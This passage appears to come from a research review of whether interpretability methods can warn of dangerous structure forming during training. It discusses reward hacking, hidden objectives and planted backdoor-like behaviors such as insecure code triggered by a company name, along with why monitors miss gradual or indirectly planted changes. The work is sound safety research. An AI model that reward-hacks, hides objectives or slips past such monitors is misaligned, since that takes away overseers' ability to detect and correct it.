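But a sudden change in behavior can come from gradual change inside the network. Barez and colleagues give the example of grokking in networks that learn modular addition. The circuit that solves new examples grows steadily while accuracy on them stays near chance, and accuracy jumps only later. A detector that looked for abrupt internal changes could miss the whole period when a warning would be useful. Researchers can track this growth with a "progress measure", a number that rises as the circuit forms, but they usually need to understand the finished circuit before they can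 define one.

Some jumps also come from how the test is scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model's accuracy on each token improves from 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 11% to 60%. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures such as the loss on single examples.

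Small changes are also hard to detect because they barely affect the average loss, and a whole-model LLC can miss them too. In the two-layer language model, two induction heads fell within a single LLC stage even though they formed thousands of steps apart. A change in one component would be even easier to miss in a large model, which has many more components. The field's founders acknowledged that only a few large structures might form in transitions.

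Refined LLCs and per-token losses can reveal smaller changes, but researchers have to choose which component or text to examine, and they may not know which to choose when the danger is unknown. So while there is good evidence that some important structures form in detectable transitions, there is much weaker evidence that dangerous ones would.

### Has anyone predicted a change in advance?

Internal changes sometimes come well before the behavior they support. In the two-layer model, the heads that later became induction heads began to compose with earlier heads thousands of steps before the circuit affected predictions. Barez and colleagues describe another example, in which attention circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, and performance then improved rapidly.

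In nearly all such cases, researchers first studied the finished mechanism and then looked for signs of it in saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues say the same of the LLC, which nobody had yet used to predict a transition. They conclude that early-warning signals can't be considered reliable until they pass tests on predictions made in advance. Hindsight makes the task much easier because researchers already know which structure formed, which measure shows it and roughly when to look, while a developer watching a new kind of danger emerge would know none of these things.

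Researchers have made forecasts with other methods. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on a task with different amounts of data and measured how much sooner the ability appeared. They could then predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Jones and colleagues used a small sample of questions to estimate how often rare harmful answers would occur among up to a thousand times as many questions. Neither forecast relies on finding a transition inside the network. To be worth using, a structural monitor would have to improve on forecasts like these.

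Work on post-training comes closer to early warning. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had used Ai2's open post-training data and models to predict changes in a model's behavior, trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples and test fixes. Such predictions are the strongest evidence when researchers record them before the training run. The classifier that tracked seven traits during fine-tuning usually did not give a warning before the behavior appeared.

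### How many alarms would be false?

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if harmful changes are rare. Suppose a developer's training runs contain 10,000 detectable changes, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor catches 9 of them. Most of its alarms will be false if it also flags more than 9 of the 9,990 harmless changes.

| Share of harmless changes flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
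|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

If each alarm takes a researcher a week to investigate, the monitor in the first row creates almost ten years of work. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they could be worse, since the founders also warned that transitions might happen almost constantly.

The seven-trait classifier wrongly flagged only 2.0% of safe checkpoints, in an experiment that included many dangerous ones. If one checkpoint in a thousand were dangerous, the same error rate would produce about 20 false alarms for every dangerous checkpoint.

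Other predictors are much less accurate. Barez and colleagues report that Abahana and colleagues predicted future reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.82. This means the predictor scores a random case that leads to reward hacking above a random case that doesn't 82% of the time. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful cases would also flag about half of the harmless ones.

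A second test can remove many false alarms. In the first row of the table, a second test with the same error rates would leave about 8 real alarms and 25 false ones, so about a quarter would be real. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. LLC estimates and the Fisher trace ranked the components of Pythia-1B almost identically, so using one to check the other would help little. A behavioral test or an ablation would be a better second check.

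### From an alarm to a decision

An alarm shows that something changed, but researchers still have to find out what. Identifying the multigram circuit took several experiments on a network with only 3 million weights. A company in the middle of an expensive training run would want an answer within days.

Barez and colleagues set out a procedure for acting on an alarm:

- The developer chooses a quantity to monitor and decides in advance which values are acceptable.
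- If the quantity leaves that range, the developer changes the data or the training method, or returns to an earlier checkpoint.
- The developer then tests whether the unwanted ability is gone and whether it comes back as training continues.

Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale. The best-developed example uses persona vectors, which let researchers track a trait during fine-tuning, steer the model to acquire less of it, and flag training data likely to cause it.

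Intervening can also do damage, as the badly timed change to BERT's training did. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorize more of what remained. Repeating the procedure until the alarm stops is also risky, because some of the changes a developer tries might make the structure harder to detect without making the model safer. The final check should therefore use a test that played no part in choosing the change.

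### What should the research aim for?

The founders' more modest goal was to tell other researchers when and where to look. This goal is easier to meet, because alarms can save researchers time even if most of them are false. Vanessa Kosoy's preferred goal, explaining generalization, could help with safety even if dangerous structure forms gradually and no monitor can catch it.

Google DeepMind's team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely, which it considers far out of reach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends "proxy tasks", measurable problems on which success would be evidence of progress toward safety. The team draws this lesson from its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024, when it spent much of the year improving how accurately they reconstructed activations but learned more about their usefulness by testing them on practical tasks. Nanda (2025),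 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, adds that simple steering was more effective than complex methods in Anthropic's work on test awareness.

By this standard, another LLC curve that matches known stages would be weak evidence that these methods can give early warning. Predicting a hidden behavior before it appears would be a much better proxy task. One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that judging research by its expected usefulness discourages important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. That is a reason to keep funding the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory can give early warning.

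Learning theory may show when to intervene. To decide what to aim for, Resolution proposes using scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check alone. Resolution also describes a more ambitious goal than early warning, which is a theory good enough that developers might be able to rule out some bad outcomes before training a model, by analyzing the training data and the optimization process.

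### Monitoring inside OpenAI

Outside researchers are now getting some access to training at a leading AI company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced work with four organizations, including Goodfire. OpenAI says the main objective of Goodfire's work is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyze models' internals. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

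The announcement does not say that Goodfire will use singular learning theory or try to predict transitions. Goodfire's recent research includes probes that use a model's internal signals to detect reward hacking as it happens. This is useful, but different from detecting the structure that will later produce reward hacking.

Two of the other organizations will get checkpoints. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, will receive selected training checkpoints and data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program but says it falls short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Still, this kind of access could allow a prospective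 test on a frontier model.

### What would a decisive test look like?

In a convincing test, one team would plant unwanted behaviors in some training runs, and analysts would try to detect them before the models show them. For example, the team could train 40 models and toss a coin for each to decide whether to plant a behavior, such as writing insecure code when a prompt mentions a certain company. The other models would get extra data that matches the planted data in length, subject and style but doesn't contain the behavior. The team would vary how it plants the behaviors and when in training it starts.

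A second team receives the checkpoints in order, without knowing which runs contain a planted behavior or what the behaviors are. Before seeing each new checkpoint, it records whether an unwanted structure is forming, which components are involved, what the model will do and by which step. Nobody can change these predictions later. A third team makes its own predictions from the same checkpoints using only behavioral tests and the loss. The structural methods pass if the second team gives correct warnings earlier than the third, or finds behaviors that the third misses, without many more false alarms.

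If the analysts only guessed whether each run had a planted behavior, they would have about a 2% chance of getting 27 or more of the 40 right. False alarms are harder to measure. With no false alarms in 20 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14% per run. To show that a monitor flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless changes, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 independent harmless changes without a false alarm.

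The last step would be to test whether the warning was useful. Researchers would train two copies of the model onward from the checkpoint that triggered the warning, one unchanged and one with the analysts' proposed fix. If the behavior appeared only in the unchanged copy, and the modified copy was otherwise as capable, the whole early-warning argument would have held in that case.

Part of this design has a precedent. In a blind auditing game in 2025, teams found a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. But they searched a finished model, after the structure had formed.

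### Planted behaviors may be too easy to find

Researchers call models with deliberately planted behaviors "model organisms". *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether how a behavior is planted affects how easily interpretability methods can find it. The study used two open models with about 1 billion parameters each and three harmless behaviors: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

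They planted each behavior in seven ways and adjusted training so the resulting models showed it about equally often. Some models trained on example conversations, some on documents that mentioned the behavior indirectly, and some on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO). In the most realistic version, they rebuilt the model's original DPO stage with the behavior worked into its data. They also made "students" by training a different base model on the answers of a model that already had the behavior.

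One method tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator that didn't know the behavior used the oracle's answers to guess it.

| How the model got the behavior | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven kinds of direct training | 41.1% |
| Rebuilt DPO stage only | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
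| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The same behavior can therefore be fairly easy or very hard to find, depending on how the model learned it. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one family of models where the team tried it, so the gaps are unlikely to be random variation between runs. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had expected to hide a behavior, had no consistent effect.

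Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct fine-tuning may leave an obvious trace because the training text is written in an unnatural style. A student model trained on another model's ordinary answers may not pick up that trace. In a test of early warning, analysts might similarly detect only the unusual data but appear to have detected the planted behavior. The clean runs should therefore include equally unusual but harmless data, and a method should have to succeed across several ways of planting the behavior.

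The interpretability techniques generally worked better when researchers could compare the altered model with the original, which is encouraging for developmental methods. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural counterpart to compare against, but anyone with checkpoints can compare a model with its own earlier versions. However, those versions also differ from the current model in everything else it has learned since.

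The study examined only finished models and did not test LLCs or susceptibilities. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviors planted earlier in training to be harder to detect, because they would be more entangled with everything else the model learns.
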